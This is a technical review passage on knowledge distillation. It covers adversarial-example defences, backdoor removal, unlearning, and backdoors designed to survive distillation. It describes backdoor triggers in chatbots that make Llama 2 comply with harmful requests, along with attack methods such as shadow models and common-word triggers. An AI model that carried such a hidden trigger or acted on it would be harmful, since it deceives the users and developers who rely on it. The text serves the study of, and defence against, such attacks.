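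The cat photograph from the previous section has logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −2 for "truck". To produce the same probabilities at a temperature of 100, a network must have logits of 500, 300 and −200. When the temperature drops to 1, those logits go into the softmax undivided. The probability of "dog" falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, and the probability of "cat" is almost 1.

This makes the computed gradient zero. In the formula, the term with j = i is zero, and every other term contains the product of two different classes' probabilities, at least one of which is now 10⁻⁸⁷ or smaller. The usual 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent a positive number much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so these terms are rounded to zero. An attacker who relies on the gradient cannot tell which pixels to change.

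But the network is as easy to fool as it was before the temperature dropped. It predicts the class with the largest logit, and dividing all the logits by the same number does not change which one is largest. The decision boundary, which separates images classified as "cat" from those classified as "dog", is therefore the same at both temperatures, so an altered photograph that crosses it at a temperature of 100 also crosses it at 1.

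### The refutation

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, slightly modified the attack that Papernot's team had used, mainly by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient. An attacker can do this on their own copy of the network. Against an MNIST network distilled at a temperature of 100, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing fewer than 5% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86%. The comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it provides no evidence that distillation helped.

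*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three stronger attacks. Each keeps a different measure small: the number of altered pixels, the overall size of the change, or the largest change to any single pixel. All three succeeded on every image tested from MNIST and CIFAR-10, whether or not the network had been trained with distillation.

Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment. The older attack's success fell as steeply as it had for Papernot's team. But when they used one of their own attacks, the size of the change needed to fool the network had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05).

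Retraining on soft targets had some effect because the second network has its own decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average overall change needed to fool the network rose from 0.33 to 0.60, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The relative increase is sizeable, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values alters each by only about 1% of its range. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.76 to 2.2.

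An attacker can fool a distilled network without using its gradients, because adversarial inputs that work on one network often work on another, a property called transferability. Carlini and Wagner created adversarial images on an ordinary network and tried them on a distilled one. Images that barely fooled the first network often failed on the second, but the success rate reached 100% for images that the first network misclassified with high confidence.

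The fast gradient sign method kept failing against distilled networks even after the logits were divided by T, and the researchers who tested this did not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a targeted version of the method gets past the defence.

Researchers now call this kind of failure gradient masking. The defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial inputs. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* gives defensive distillation as an example.

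The 0.45% figure correctly measured one attack, but treating it as a property of the network was a mistake. Carlini and Wagner recommended finding out why an attack fails, and then trying attacks designed for that particular defence. They also recommended testing adversarial inputs made on an undefended network. Attacks that use no gradients are another useful check, since masking should not stop them.

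### Adversarially robust distillation

The most effective defence in practice is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial inputs throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. It works best with large networks, so a small network for a phone gets less protection. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) asked whether a small student could inherit this protection from an adversarially trained teacher.

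Their method, ARD, changes Hinton's loss in one place. The student must match the teacher's answer for a clean image while looking at an altered version of it. With α again as the weight on the hard labels, the developer minimises the average over the training images of

L = α · H(y, Q(x)) + (1 − α) · T² · KL(P(x), Q(x + δ))

Here x is an image and y its label, P(x) is the teacher's set of probabilities for the clean image, and Q(x + δ) is the student's set for the altered one. Both sets in the second term use temperature T. The alteration δ is the worst one for the student within a fixed limit:

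δ = the change, of at most ε per colour value, that maximises H(y, Q(x + δ))

At each training step, the software searches for the δ that most increases the student's error, then adjusts the student so that its answer for x + δ moves closer to the teacher's answer for x. The software needs a new δ each time because the student keeps changing. The teacher only processes clean images, so the developer can store its outputs in advance. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α to 0, so the labels mattered only in the search for δ.

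They ran their main tests on CIFAR-10 with a teacher of about 11 million parameters and a student of about 2.3 million. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 and used gradients to improve the alteration 20 times. "Robust teacher" means a teacher that had undergone adversarial training:

| Network | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 94.75% | 0.0% |
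| Student, plain distillation from ordinary teacher | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| Student, ARD from ordinary teacher | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Robust teacher | 76.54% | 44.46% |
| Student, plain distillation from robust teacher | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Student, ARD from robust teacher | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| Student, adversarial training without a teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |

Plain distillation gives the clearest evidence that a student can inherit its teacher's robustness. Students trained only on clean images had 38.21% accuracy under attack when the teacher was robust, and 0% when the teacher was ordinary. Goldblum and colleagues used a temperature of 30 for CIFAR-10, so a high training temperature did not by itself protect against this attack.

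The 50.22% for ARD is higher, but less of it comes from the teacher. The student trains on adversarial images of its own, which gave it 44.61% even with a teacher that had no robustness. A robust teacher added about 5.6 points. ARD beat ordinary adversarial training of the same small network by 3.3 points. Students trained with ARD also kept their advantage when the researchers increased the attack from 20 steps to 1,000, or restarted it 100 times from random positions.

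The transfer of robustness through plain distillation was easily disrupted. Giving the hard labels a weight of only 5% reduced the student's accuracy under attack from 38.21% to 9.65%, while its accuracy on clean images rose to 91.58%. Training on the labels reinforces any feature that helps on clean images, including features that an attacker can easily disturb.

Some robust teachers also passed on little of their robustness through plain distillation. One teacher with about 46 million parameters had an accuracy under attack of 56.61%, but its plainly distilled student had only 21.69%. A student trained from the same teacher with ARD reached 50.42%. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, a robust teacher had an accuracy under attack of 28.36%. Its student had 1.30% with plain distillation and 27.64% with ARD.

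The improvement takes more computing time. On one graphics processor, ARD took about 41 hours, the same as adversarial training, while plain distillation took about five. A faster version of ARD also took about five hours, but its student's accuracy under attack was only 37.07%.

### Robust distillation in 2025 and 2026

Later methods change what the teacher contributes. RSLAD uses the teacher's outputs in both the search for δ and the loss. IAD gives the teacher less weight on images where its answers under attack seem unreliable. AdaAD uses both the student and the teacher to search for δ, and IGDM also transfers information about the teacher's gradients to the student.

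These methods have a problem that resembles the one in ordinary distillation, where a more accurate teacher may fail to improve the student. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, used RSLAD to distil four public robust teachers into the same small CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks:

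| Teacher's accuracy under attack | Student's accuracy under attack | Share of student's adversarial images that transfer to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 44.07% | 20% |
| 64.20% | 50.94% | 68% |
| 63.38% | 41.08% | 15% |
| 56.94% | 52.21% | 98% |

The strongest teacher produced a worse student than the weakest one. That student also did worse than a network of the same size that reached 46.46% with an established form of adversarial training and no teacher. Earlier researchers had blamed the difference in size between teacher and student, but Lee and Chung found no consistent relation between the teacher's size and the result.

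The last column of the table fits the results better. Under the paper's definition, an adversarial image transfers if it shifts the teacher's output in roughly the way an attack on the teacher itself would. The student's adversarial images hardly changed the outputs of the teachers in the first and third rows, which still gave the right class a probability close to 1, so their soft targets were little better than hard labels. The students kept improving on the training images but got worse on new ones.

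Lee and Chung's method, SAAD, gives more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain. With the 73.71% teacher, it raised the student to 50.34%. They also attacked students with three methods that use no gradients, which would expose a defence that relied on gradient masking. Such a defence usually scores lower on these attacks than under AutoAttack, but a SAAD student of another very confident teacher scored higher, at between 55% and 60% compared with 50.35%.

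In a second paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026), the same researchers looked for the cause. They trained 60 copies of each of several networks, using different methods and random starting points, and recorded which training images every copy got wrong under attack. Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, there were 8,979 such images for a small network and 1,559 for a much larger one. So a large teacher can learn to robustly classify thousands of images that a small student apparently cannot.

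The gradient of the soft-target loss is proportional to q − p, the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose there are two classes and the student can find no robust feature in an image, so q is 0.5. If the teacher is also unsure, p is 0.5, the gradient is zero, and the image does not change the student's weights. If the teacher is certain, p is 1 and training continues to update the weights. The student can then lower its loss only by memorising accidental details of that image, which an attacker can exploit. Lee and Chung proved that this happens in a simplified two-layer network and saw the same pattern in real networks.

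They then tested ARD and its four successors with one confident and one uncertain teacher. The students' accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 40.68% with the confident teacher and 50.59% with the uncertain one. With either teacher, the best and worst methods were four to six points apart, so the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. They recommend a robust teacher that is unsure about the images a small network cannot learn. A teacher's own robustness was a misleading guide, since the more robust of the public teachers they tried tended to produce weaker students.

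*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the approach to certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within a given limit will change the network's answer. The experiments described here all used classifiers for small images, and even the best students got nearly half of the images wrong under attack.

### Where the robustness came from

In defensive distillation, the first network had no robustness to pass on to the second. The high temperature and soft targets changed how the second network trained, but did not make it classify altered images correctly. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) describes the view that has emerged from recent research, that robustness comes from adversarial training and distillation is an efficient way to transfer it.

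Goldblum and colleagues' results support this view, though adversarial training can be applied to the student as well as to the teacher. Changing the training procedure without adversarial inputs did not make a network robust. But once a teacher was robust, a student a fifth of its size could acquire most of that robustness from clean images alone.

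## The case that distillation removes backdoors

A student learns only from the inputs in the transfer set and the teacher's outputs on them. A well-made backdoored teacher behaves like an ordinary model on inputs without the trigger. If no input in the transfer set contains the trigger, the student has no example of the backdoor to learn from. Distillation would then remove the backdoor even if the user did not know the trigger or that the teacher had a backdoor.

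Yoshida and Fujino (2020) proposed distillation as a defence for image classifiers trained on poisoned data in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*. In *Disabling Backdoor and Identifying Poison Data by using Knowledge Distillation* (2020), they also used it to identify the poisoned images, since a clean student should agree with the teacher on ordinary images and disagree on triggered ones. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) give the reasoning for the defence most directly in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*: clean images do not activate the teacher's response to the trigger, so distillation transfers only the teacher's normal behaviour.

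### A linear model with one trigger weight

A very small model makes the argument exact. Suppose a classifier has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs using two numbers. The number x describes the sign itself and runs from −1 for a clear stop sign to +1 for a clear speed-limit sign. The number t is 1 if the sign has a yellow Post-it on it and 0 if it does not. The backdoored teacher computes one logit,

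v = 2x + 10t

and answers "speed limit" if v is positive and "stop" if v is negative. On clean signs t is 0, so the teacher is always right. A clear stop sign with a Post-it has a logit of −2 + 10 = 8, and the teacher answers "speed limit".

The student has the same form but its own weights, w and u:

z = wx + ut

Training minimises L = ½(z − v)², which matches the student's logit to the teacher's. The gradients are

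∂L/∂w = (z − v)x

∂L/∂u = (z − v)t

If no sign in the transfer set has a Post-it, t is 0 in every example and the gradient for u is always zero. Training never changes u, however long it runs. A cross-entropy loss gives the same result, because its gradient for u also contains the factor t. The final value of u is therefore whatever it was at the start:

| | Weights before (w, u) | Weights after (w, u) | Logit for a stop sign with a Post-it |
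|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh student | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | −2 ("stop") |
| Copy of the teacher | 2, 10 | 2, 10 | 8 ("speed limit") |

In practice a fresh student starts with small random weights, so u might be 0.05 instead of 0, which does not change the answer. The copy already matches the teacher, so its loss is zero and training does not change its weights. The two students give identical answers on every clean sign, so a user who tested only on clean signs could not tell them apart.

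Most weights in a real network contribute to many features, so training on clean images can also strengthen or weaken the response to a trigger. An attacker can use this to design a backdoor that survives distillation. Some traits also pass to a student through data that seem unrelated to them.

A fresh student also needs a lot of data, and a defender usually has little. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, trained several networks from scratch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. These networks reached 61% to 65% accuracy, compared with 86% for a backdoored network trained on the full set. Most defences therefore keep some or all of the backdoored model's weights, even though the toy model suggests the backdoor will stay in them.

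### Resetting part of the network

Pang and colleagues made the student by copying the teacher, an 18-layer network, and giving random new values to about a fifth of the weights. They reset only 1% of the weights in the earliest layers, because those layers detect simple features that are hard to relearn from a small dataset, and 27% in the deepest blocks. When they reset mostly early layers instead, average accuracy fell to about 86%. They then trained the student to match the teacher's soft targets on clean images, which didn't need labels.

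They tested the method on CIFAR-10 against six attacks, with 14 backdoored models for each. The triggers included a small checkerboard, faint noise over the whole image (the Blended attack) and a slight warping of the image (WaNet). The table gives averages over the six attacks:

| Transfer set | ASR | Accuracy, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.18% | 92.74% |
| 2,500 CIFAR-10 images | 3.74% | 91.59% |
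| 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | 4.87% | 92.11% |
| 2,500 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% | 91.06% |
| A more varied set of photographs, from 1,000 classes | 9.71% | 91.99% |
| 2,500 traffic signs | 17.99% | 82.59% |

When distillation used images like those the teacher was built to classify, the backdoor almost disappeared and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. For a traffic-sign classifier, distillation with 2,500 unlabelled images of traffic signs reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.48% to 0.54%.

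When Pang and colleagues replaced the soft targets with the teacher's top answer for each image, the average ASR was 2.77% and the accuracy was 90.50%. Soft targets made the student slightly more accurate, but distillation removed the backdoor even without them. This fits the argument, which depends on what is in the transfer set, not on how much detail the teacher's outputs contain.

Unrelated images were less reliable than the averages suggest. WaNet still had an ASR of 83.89% after cleaning with traffic signs, and Blended had 61.75% after cleaning with Tiny-ImageNet. Adding more unrelated photographs raised the ASR for three of the attacks. Pang and colleagues suspect that some photographs from the internet contain faint noise that resembles the triggers. If so, the user needs untampered images that also do not happen to resemble the trigger, which is hard to check without knowing the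 trigger.

A user with no suitable images can generate synthetic ones, but then cannot be sure the transfer set is clean. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* covers ten backdoor attacks and warns that distillation on synthetic inputs may transfer the backdoor.

Cleaning worked less well when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data. After cleaning, the checkerboard backdoor had an ASR of 3.0% when 10% of the data was poisoned and 19.3% when 20% was. Pang and colleagues think this happens because heavy poisoning gives the teacher a general bias towards the attacker's chosen class, which the student inherits.

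### Neural Attention Distillation

Li and colleagues kept all of the backdoored network's weights and changed the teacher instead. Their method, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), requires a small set of clean, labelled images, usually 5% of the training data. The defender copies the backdoored network and fine-tunes the copy, training it briefly on these images. The fine-tuned copy becomes the teacher, and the original backdoored network becomes the student. The student trains on the same images, using both the labels and the teacher's attention maps.

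An attention map shows which parts of an image a layer responds to most. (It is not the same as the "attention" inside a language model.) A layer of an image classifier produces many grids of numbers, called channels, each of which responds to a different feature. NAD squares the values and adds them up across the channels:

A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

Here Fᵢ is the grid for channel i, and A(F) is a single grid with one number for each position. Squaring gives the strongest responses the most influence. In a backdoored network, the values of A(F) for a triggered image are largest where the trigger is.

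At each chosen layer, the distillation loss is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, after scaling both to length 1:

L_NAD = ‖ A(F_T)/‖A(F_T)‖ − A(F_S)/‖A(F_S)‖ ‖

F_T and F_S are the teacher's and student's channels, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The total loss adds this distance, at three depths in the network, to the ordinary cross-entropy with the labels:

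L = H(y, q) + β · Σₗ L_NAD(layer l)

The number β sets the weight of the attention maps. Li and colleagues tested the method on six attacks, five on CIFAR-10 and one, Refool, on traffic signs:

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, NAD | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 4.77% | 85.65% | 81.17% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.76% | 19.63% | 81.24% | 79.16% |
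| Blend | 99.97% | 36.60% | 4.04% | 84.95% | 81.68% |
| Clean-label | 99.21% | 75.08% | 9.18% | 82.43% | 80.34% |
| SIG | 99.91% | 9.18% | 2.52% | 84.36% | 81.95% |
| Refool | 95.16% | 14.38% | 3.18% | 82.38% | 80.73% |
| Average | 99.04% | 37.36% | 7.22% | 83.50% | 80.83% |

In the toy model, fine-tuning a copy on clean images could not remove the backdoor, but here it removed a good part of it. Shared weights are one likely reason. Li and colleagues suggest that the random image shifts used in training also help. The software fills the gap left by each shift with black, and these black edges may resemble a black-and-white trigger. Training would then pair something like the trigger with the correct label, and the network would learn to ignore it.

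Trigger-like patterns may help or harm, depending on where the labels come from. In Pang and colleagues' method, they come from the backdoored teacher, so an input that happens to resemble the trigger can teach the student the backdoor. In NAD, the defender supplies correct labels, so such patterns may help remove the backdoor.

NAD's teacher may still have a backdoor. Fine-tuning alone left the clean-label attack with an ASR of 75.08%, but the ASR was only 9.18% for the student that learned from a fine-tuned teacher. Li and colleagues attribute this to the transfer set, whose clean images rarely activate what remains of the backdoor in the teacher, so the student mostly learns from the teacher's normal responses. But when they trained the student for 20 passes through the data, it began to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher. They recommend stopping after about five passes, once accuracy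 on clean images stops improving. The user has to rely on accuracy because measuring the ASR requires the trigger.

Matching attention maps worked much better than matching individual channels. The BadNets attack still had an ASR of 98.44% when the student matched channels, compared with 3.81% for attention maps in the same test. According to Li and colleagues, a map that adds up all the channels provides a training signal even to backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate. But a neuron whose output is exactly zero gets no signal, because the gradient of |Fᵢ|² is 2Fᵢ, which is also zero, as with the trigger weight in the toy model. The explanation could still hold for backdoor neurons that clean images activate weakly.

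NAD lowered accuracy by about 2.7 points on average, and its effectiveness depends on the amount of clean data. With 1% of the training images, the average ASR was still 35.93% and accuracy fell by 4.69 points. With 20%, the ASR was close to zero. The user must also choose β. Li and colleagues used different values for different attacks, which a real user could not do without knowing the attack. They advise raising β until accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

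### How the image defences have held up

Pang and colleagues tested NAD on a larger network and got weaker results. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR after NAD was 11.26%, but an attack similar to the clean-label one above reached 52.74%. On traffic signs, the average was 31.83%, and SIG, which adds a pattern of stripes, still had an ASR of 96.64%. They put NAD at a disadvantage by making the stripes three times as strong for traffic signs and by training every defence for 100 passes, although Li and colleagues had warned against training NAD for too long. But ordinary users could also easily train it for too long.

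In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) ran 122,236 experiments testing 16 backdoor removal methods against eight attacks, on three datasets and four network architectures. Their survey includes Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and the method of Pang and colleagues. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better or more consistent than two early ones, and performance varied considerably between settings. A low average attack success rate across six attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence will work on a different network or against a different attack.

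The attackers in these experiments also mostly built their backdoors without planning for distillation. Li and colleagues did test one attack aimed at NAD. They moved the trigger to the centre of the image, where the object usually is, so that it would barely shift the attention map. NAD still reduced the ASR to between 4% and 6%, even for the strongest trigger, where fine-tuning alone left it at 90.77%. Li and colleagues left more advanced attacks to future work.

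In *NBA*, Ying and Wu (2023) developed a later defence that also distils from a fine-tuned teacher. Their method alters clean images to provoke backdoor-like behaviour in the student, then trains the student to respond as the teacher does to the original images. They mention an attack that Ge and colleagues built in 2021 to survive distillation, but leave it out of their analysis because it assumes a different scenario. The omission matters to a user who downloads a teacher from a stranger, because the stranger may well expect the user to distil it.

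### Defences for language models

W2SDefense (short for "weak to strong"), which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, reverses the usual roles. The defender fine-tunes a small language model on clean data, then uses it as the teacher to correct a larger, backdoored student. The defender can be fairly confident in this teacher, but needs enough clean examples of the task to train it.

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BeDKD*, tried to reduce the amount of clean data. They assume that the user has the poisoned training set but does not know which examples the attacker poisoned. Their method uses a small number of clean examples to find some of the poisoned ones, and then trains the model against the backdoor directly:

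1. The defender copies the backdoored model and trains the copy on clean texts with deliberately wrong labels. An additional loss keeps the copy's outputs and internal values close to the original's. This disrupts the copy's ordinary answers but mostly preserves its response to the trigger.
2. Both models read the training set. On a clean text their probabilities now differ, while on a poisoned text they stay close. The defender marks a text as poisoned if the average difference is below a threshold, such as 0.1.
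3. The backdoored model becomes the teacher, and another copy of it becomes the student. On clean texts, the student trains to match the labels and the teacher.
4. On the marked texts, the defender reverses the sign of the loss, so training pushes the student away from the attacker's label and the teacher's response. Training alternates between clean and marked texts.

In the toy model, the marked texts are examples with t = 1. The trigger weight now gets a gradient, and the reversed loss pushes it away from the value the attacker wanted.

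Wu and colleagues tested six attacks on BERT, a widely used language model, as a classifier of film reviews, offensive posts and news topics. Some triggers were rare words or a fixed sentence, while others were a writing style or a type of sentence structure. The figures for W2SDefense come from their own tests of it:

| Task | ASR, no defence | ASR, W2SDefense | ASR, BeDKD | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, W2SDefense | Accuracy, BeDKD |
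|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 95.95% | 27.25% | 1.79% | 90.27% | 90.48% | 90.60% |
| Offensive posts (OLID) | 97.81% | 17.61% | 1.27% | 80.56% | 79.78% | 81.97% |
| News topics (AG News) | 99.19% | 3.34% | 0.81% | 93.63% | 93.95% | 93.52% |

Neither defence reduced accuracy much. W2SDefense did best on news topics and much worse on the other two tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results on OLID to the dataset's small size. They were testing a rival method, so independent figures for W2SDefense would be more convincing.

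One of their comparisons, on film reviews, comes close to the copied student in the toy model. The student already had the backdoor, and ordinary distillation, using only clean data and soft targets, barely reduced the average attack success rate, from 95.95% with no defence to 92.91%. Adding the marked texts reduced it to 43.28%, and the full method reduced it to 1.79%.

BeDKD worked with 320 clean texts per class and 32 marked ones, and kept the ASR below 2% on film reviews with only 80 clean texts per class. The clean texts could come from a different dataset, and for offensive posts, hate-speech data or texts written by GPT-4o also worked. The search for poisoned texts missed about half of those that used a writing style as the trigger, but the method needs only a few correct finds. Its main limitation is that the defender must have some poisoned texts to find. Somebody who downloads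 only the finished model usually has none, and would have to rely on clean data. Another limitation is that the experiments tested classifiers with a few possible answers, which are much simpler than a chatbot that writes free text.

### Removing abilities that nobody planted

A developer may also want to remove an ability that a model picked up from ordinary training data, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Machine unlearning trains a finished model to lose such an ability while keeping its others. Current methods mostly suppress the ability, and brief fine-tuning can bring it back. Like a backdoor, a suppressed ability remains in the weights but does not show in ordinary use.

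In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether distillation could keep such abilities from passing to the student model. In one experiment, they trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. In another, they tried to remove a model's ability to multiply and divide while keeping its ability to add and subtract.

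The researchers began with an ideal teacher, which had never trained on the unwanted material. Two students of the same architecture learned to match this teacher's outputs almost perfectly. One started as the original model, which had the unwanted ability, and the other started with random weights. The researchers then attacked both students by fine-tuning them on the unwanted material for up to 500 steps. They tried several learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights, and counted the worst result.

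The student that started from the original model's weights relearned the ability quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the teacher. Both had learned from the same teacher and behaved almost identically before the attack, so the difference came from their starting weights. This is good evidence for the toy model's prediction about students with copied and random starting weights.

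Lee and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their experiments differ from the backdoor case. Their transfer set included Korean text and multiplication problems, so the students saw the relevant inputs but did not learn the ability, because the teacher's outputs no longer showed it. A backdoored teacher still responds to its trigger, and the defence relies on the trigger being absent from the transfer set. The experiments are therefore evidence that the starting weights matter, but not that clean data is enough to remove a backdoor.

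An ideal teacher is impractical because making one means filtering all the training data and retraining from scratch. The experiments therefore used three existing unlearning methods to make teachers. One raises the model's error on the unwanted material. Another, MaxEnt, trains the model to give every next token the same probability on that material. The third, RMU, disrupts the model's internal values when it reads that material. Distilling each teacher into a randomly initialized student slowed relearning in every case, sometimes to nearly the pace of a model that had never seen the material.

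The quality of the teacher still mattered. On arithmetic, the RMU teacher scored 62% on the problems it was supposed to retain and 6.8% on those it was supposed to forget, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning less well than the other students, though much better than the RMU teacher itself.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights without erasing them completely, then repairs the model by distillation:

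θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

θ is the weights of the unlearned model, and N is a set of random values. α sets how much of the old weights to remove, and β sets the amount of noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student starts from entirely random weights. The undamaged model is the teacher. Distillation stops when the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities it should keep, or after one pass through the training data.

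The toy model shows why partial damage may give only partial protection. With α = 0.6 and no noise, the weights 2 and 10 shrink to 0.8 and 4. Distillation on clean signs restores the ordinary weight to 2 but leaves the trigger weight at 4. A stop sign with a Post-it then has a logit of −2 + 4 = 2, so the student still outputs "speed limit". With α = 0.9, the trigger weight is 1, the logit is −1 and the student outputs "stop".

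Lee and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which a higher α slowed relearning but required more training to repair the student. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a student as resistant to relearning as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

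They then tried to remove more realistic knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 2 family. Their target was the knowledge that the WMDP test measures, which includes biology and hacking knowledge that could help an attacker. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration they tested, across seven kinds of relearning attack. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average, and some other unlearning methods offered a similar balance between safety and ability. Lee and colleagues think they trained the student too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as the original model had used.

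Even 60% of the cost of retraining is far more than ordinary unlearning costs. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, and could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost. But the student would have to start without the unwanted ability. DeepSeek's students began as existing language models, and such a student may already have learned the ability from its own training data.

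## The case that distillation passes backdoors on

The defence in the previous section assumes that a backdoored teacher behaves like an ordinary model without the trigger. Users normally check this by measuring the teacher's accuracy. But a student that trains on soft targets also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible answer, and a backdoor can change those without changing the teacher's top answer. Suppose an untampered teacher gives "speed limit" a probability of 1% on pictures of stop signs with something yellow in the background, and a backdoored teacher gives it 3%. Both answer "stop" every time, so they are equally accurate, but a student of the backdoored teacher learns to associate yellow with speed limits.

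*INK* (2023) describes a backdoored teacher as a "poisoned labeler". Every input in the transfer set may be clean, but the labels come from a tampered model. INK's trigger is based on a natural property of images, so ordinary photographs already contain it to some degree. In tests with four kinds of distillation, four older backdoors mostly failed to reach the student, while INK's attack success rate (ASR) was about as high in the student as in the teacher. Wang and Zhao's BackWeak takes a related approach, slightly changing the teacher's outputs on clean inputs so that the student learns the changes.

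### Attacks designed to survive distillation

In *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) built ADBA, the first backdoor meant to survive distillation. An attacker cannot observe the user's distillation, so Ge and colleagues imitated it by training a stand-in student, called a shadow model. They used the shadow model to find a trigger and a teacher that worked well together. A real student that learns in a similar way is then likely to inherit the backdoor.

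Across students with several different architectures, the attack success rate averaged 95.92% on MNIST digits, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 photographs and 90.19% on traffic signs. When the distillation conditions varied, it still averaged 91.72% on MNIST and 92.37% on CIFAR-10. Adding the backdoor took 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, compared with almost 200 for ordinary training.

These success rates are very high, but De Muri and colleagues point out that ADBA assumes the attacker knows exactly which dataset the student will train on. That is plausible for a public benchmark but much less so for a company's own photographs. The rates may also overstate what the students inherited. Wang and Zhao argue that many triggers developed with a stand-in student are adversarial patterns that also fool clean models.

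*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to language models. Its attack, ATBA, targets models that sort text into classes, such as positive and negative reviews. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as with a pixel, and has to replace it outright, so Cheng and colleagues used a shadow model to help search a list of candidate words. They report that more than 80% of the backdoor's effect transferred in tests on five tasks.

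The candidate words came from texts already in the attacker's target class. Cheng and colleagues removed obvious words such as "good", but words found only in positive reviews could still push a clean classifier towards "positive". They also assumed that the user distils with the same dataset and the same kind of architecture as the attacker. An attacker could make this more likely by publishing a clean dataset alongside the teacher, and a user who inspected that dataset would find nothing wrong with it.

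Inspecting the teacher may not help either. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) describes teachers that pass a check for backdoors but produce students that have them.

### Six chatbot backdoors that barely transferred

Before building their own attack, De Muri and colleagues tested whether existing chatbot backdoors survive distillation. They took six backdoored versions of Llama 2 and distilled each into a clean Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They used logit distillation on Alpaca, the public collection of instructions. Each backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the false trigger rate (FTR) and the ASR on 300 such requests:

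| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher's FTR | Teacher's ASR | Student's FTR | Student's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| MTBA | Any of "BadMagic", "OpenAI", "2024" | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA | The same three words together | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
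| RLHF-p | "SUDO" | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

No student had an attack success rate above 5.7%. In three of the six students, the trigger did not increase harmful replies, and the largest increase was three percentage points, or about nine replies out of 300.

Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, so their students had little to inherit. The last row is much better evidence that distillation removed backdoor behavior, because the teacher complied with 93.3% of the triggered requests and its student with only 2.0%. However, a careful user might have rejected that teacher, since it also complied with one in eight harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

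These results support the case for distillation as a defence. Like the defence's supporters, De Muri and colleagues attribute them to the absence of the trigger from the transfer set. The trigger words appear in about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all. But the attackers, who did not plan for distillation, chose rare words so that ordinary users would not set off the backdoor by accident. An attacker who expects the user to distil the model can choose different words.

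### A trigger made of common words

If a backdoor's trigger is a single common word, the backdoor appears in ordinary use and somebody notices, but if the word is rare, the student has almost no chance to learn the backdoor. De Muri and colleagues avoided both problems with an attack called T-MTB ("transferable multi-token backdoor"), whose trigger is several words that are common individually but rarely occur together.

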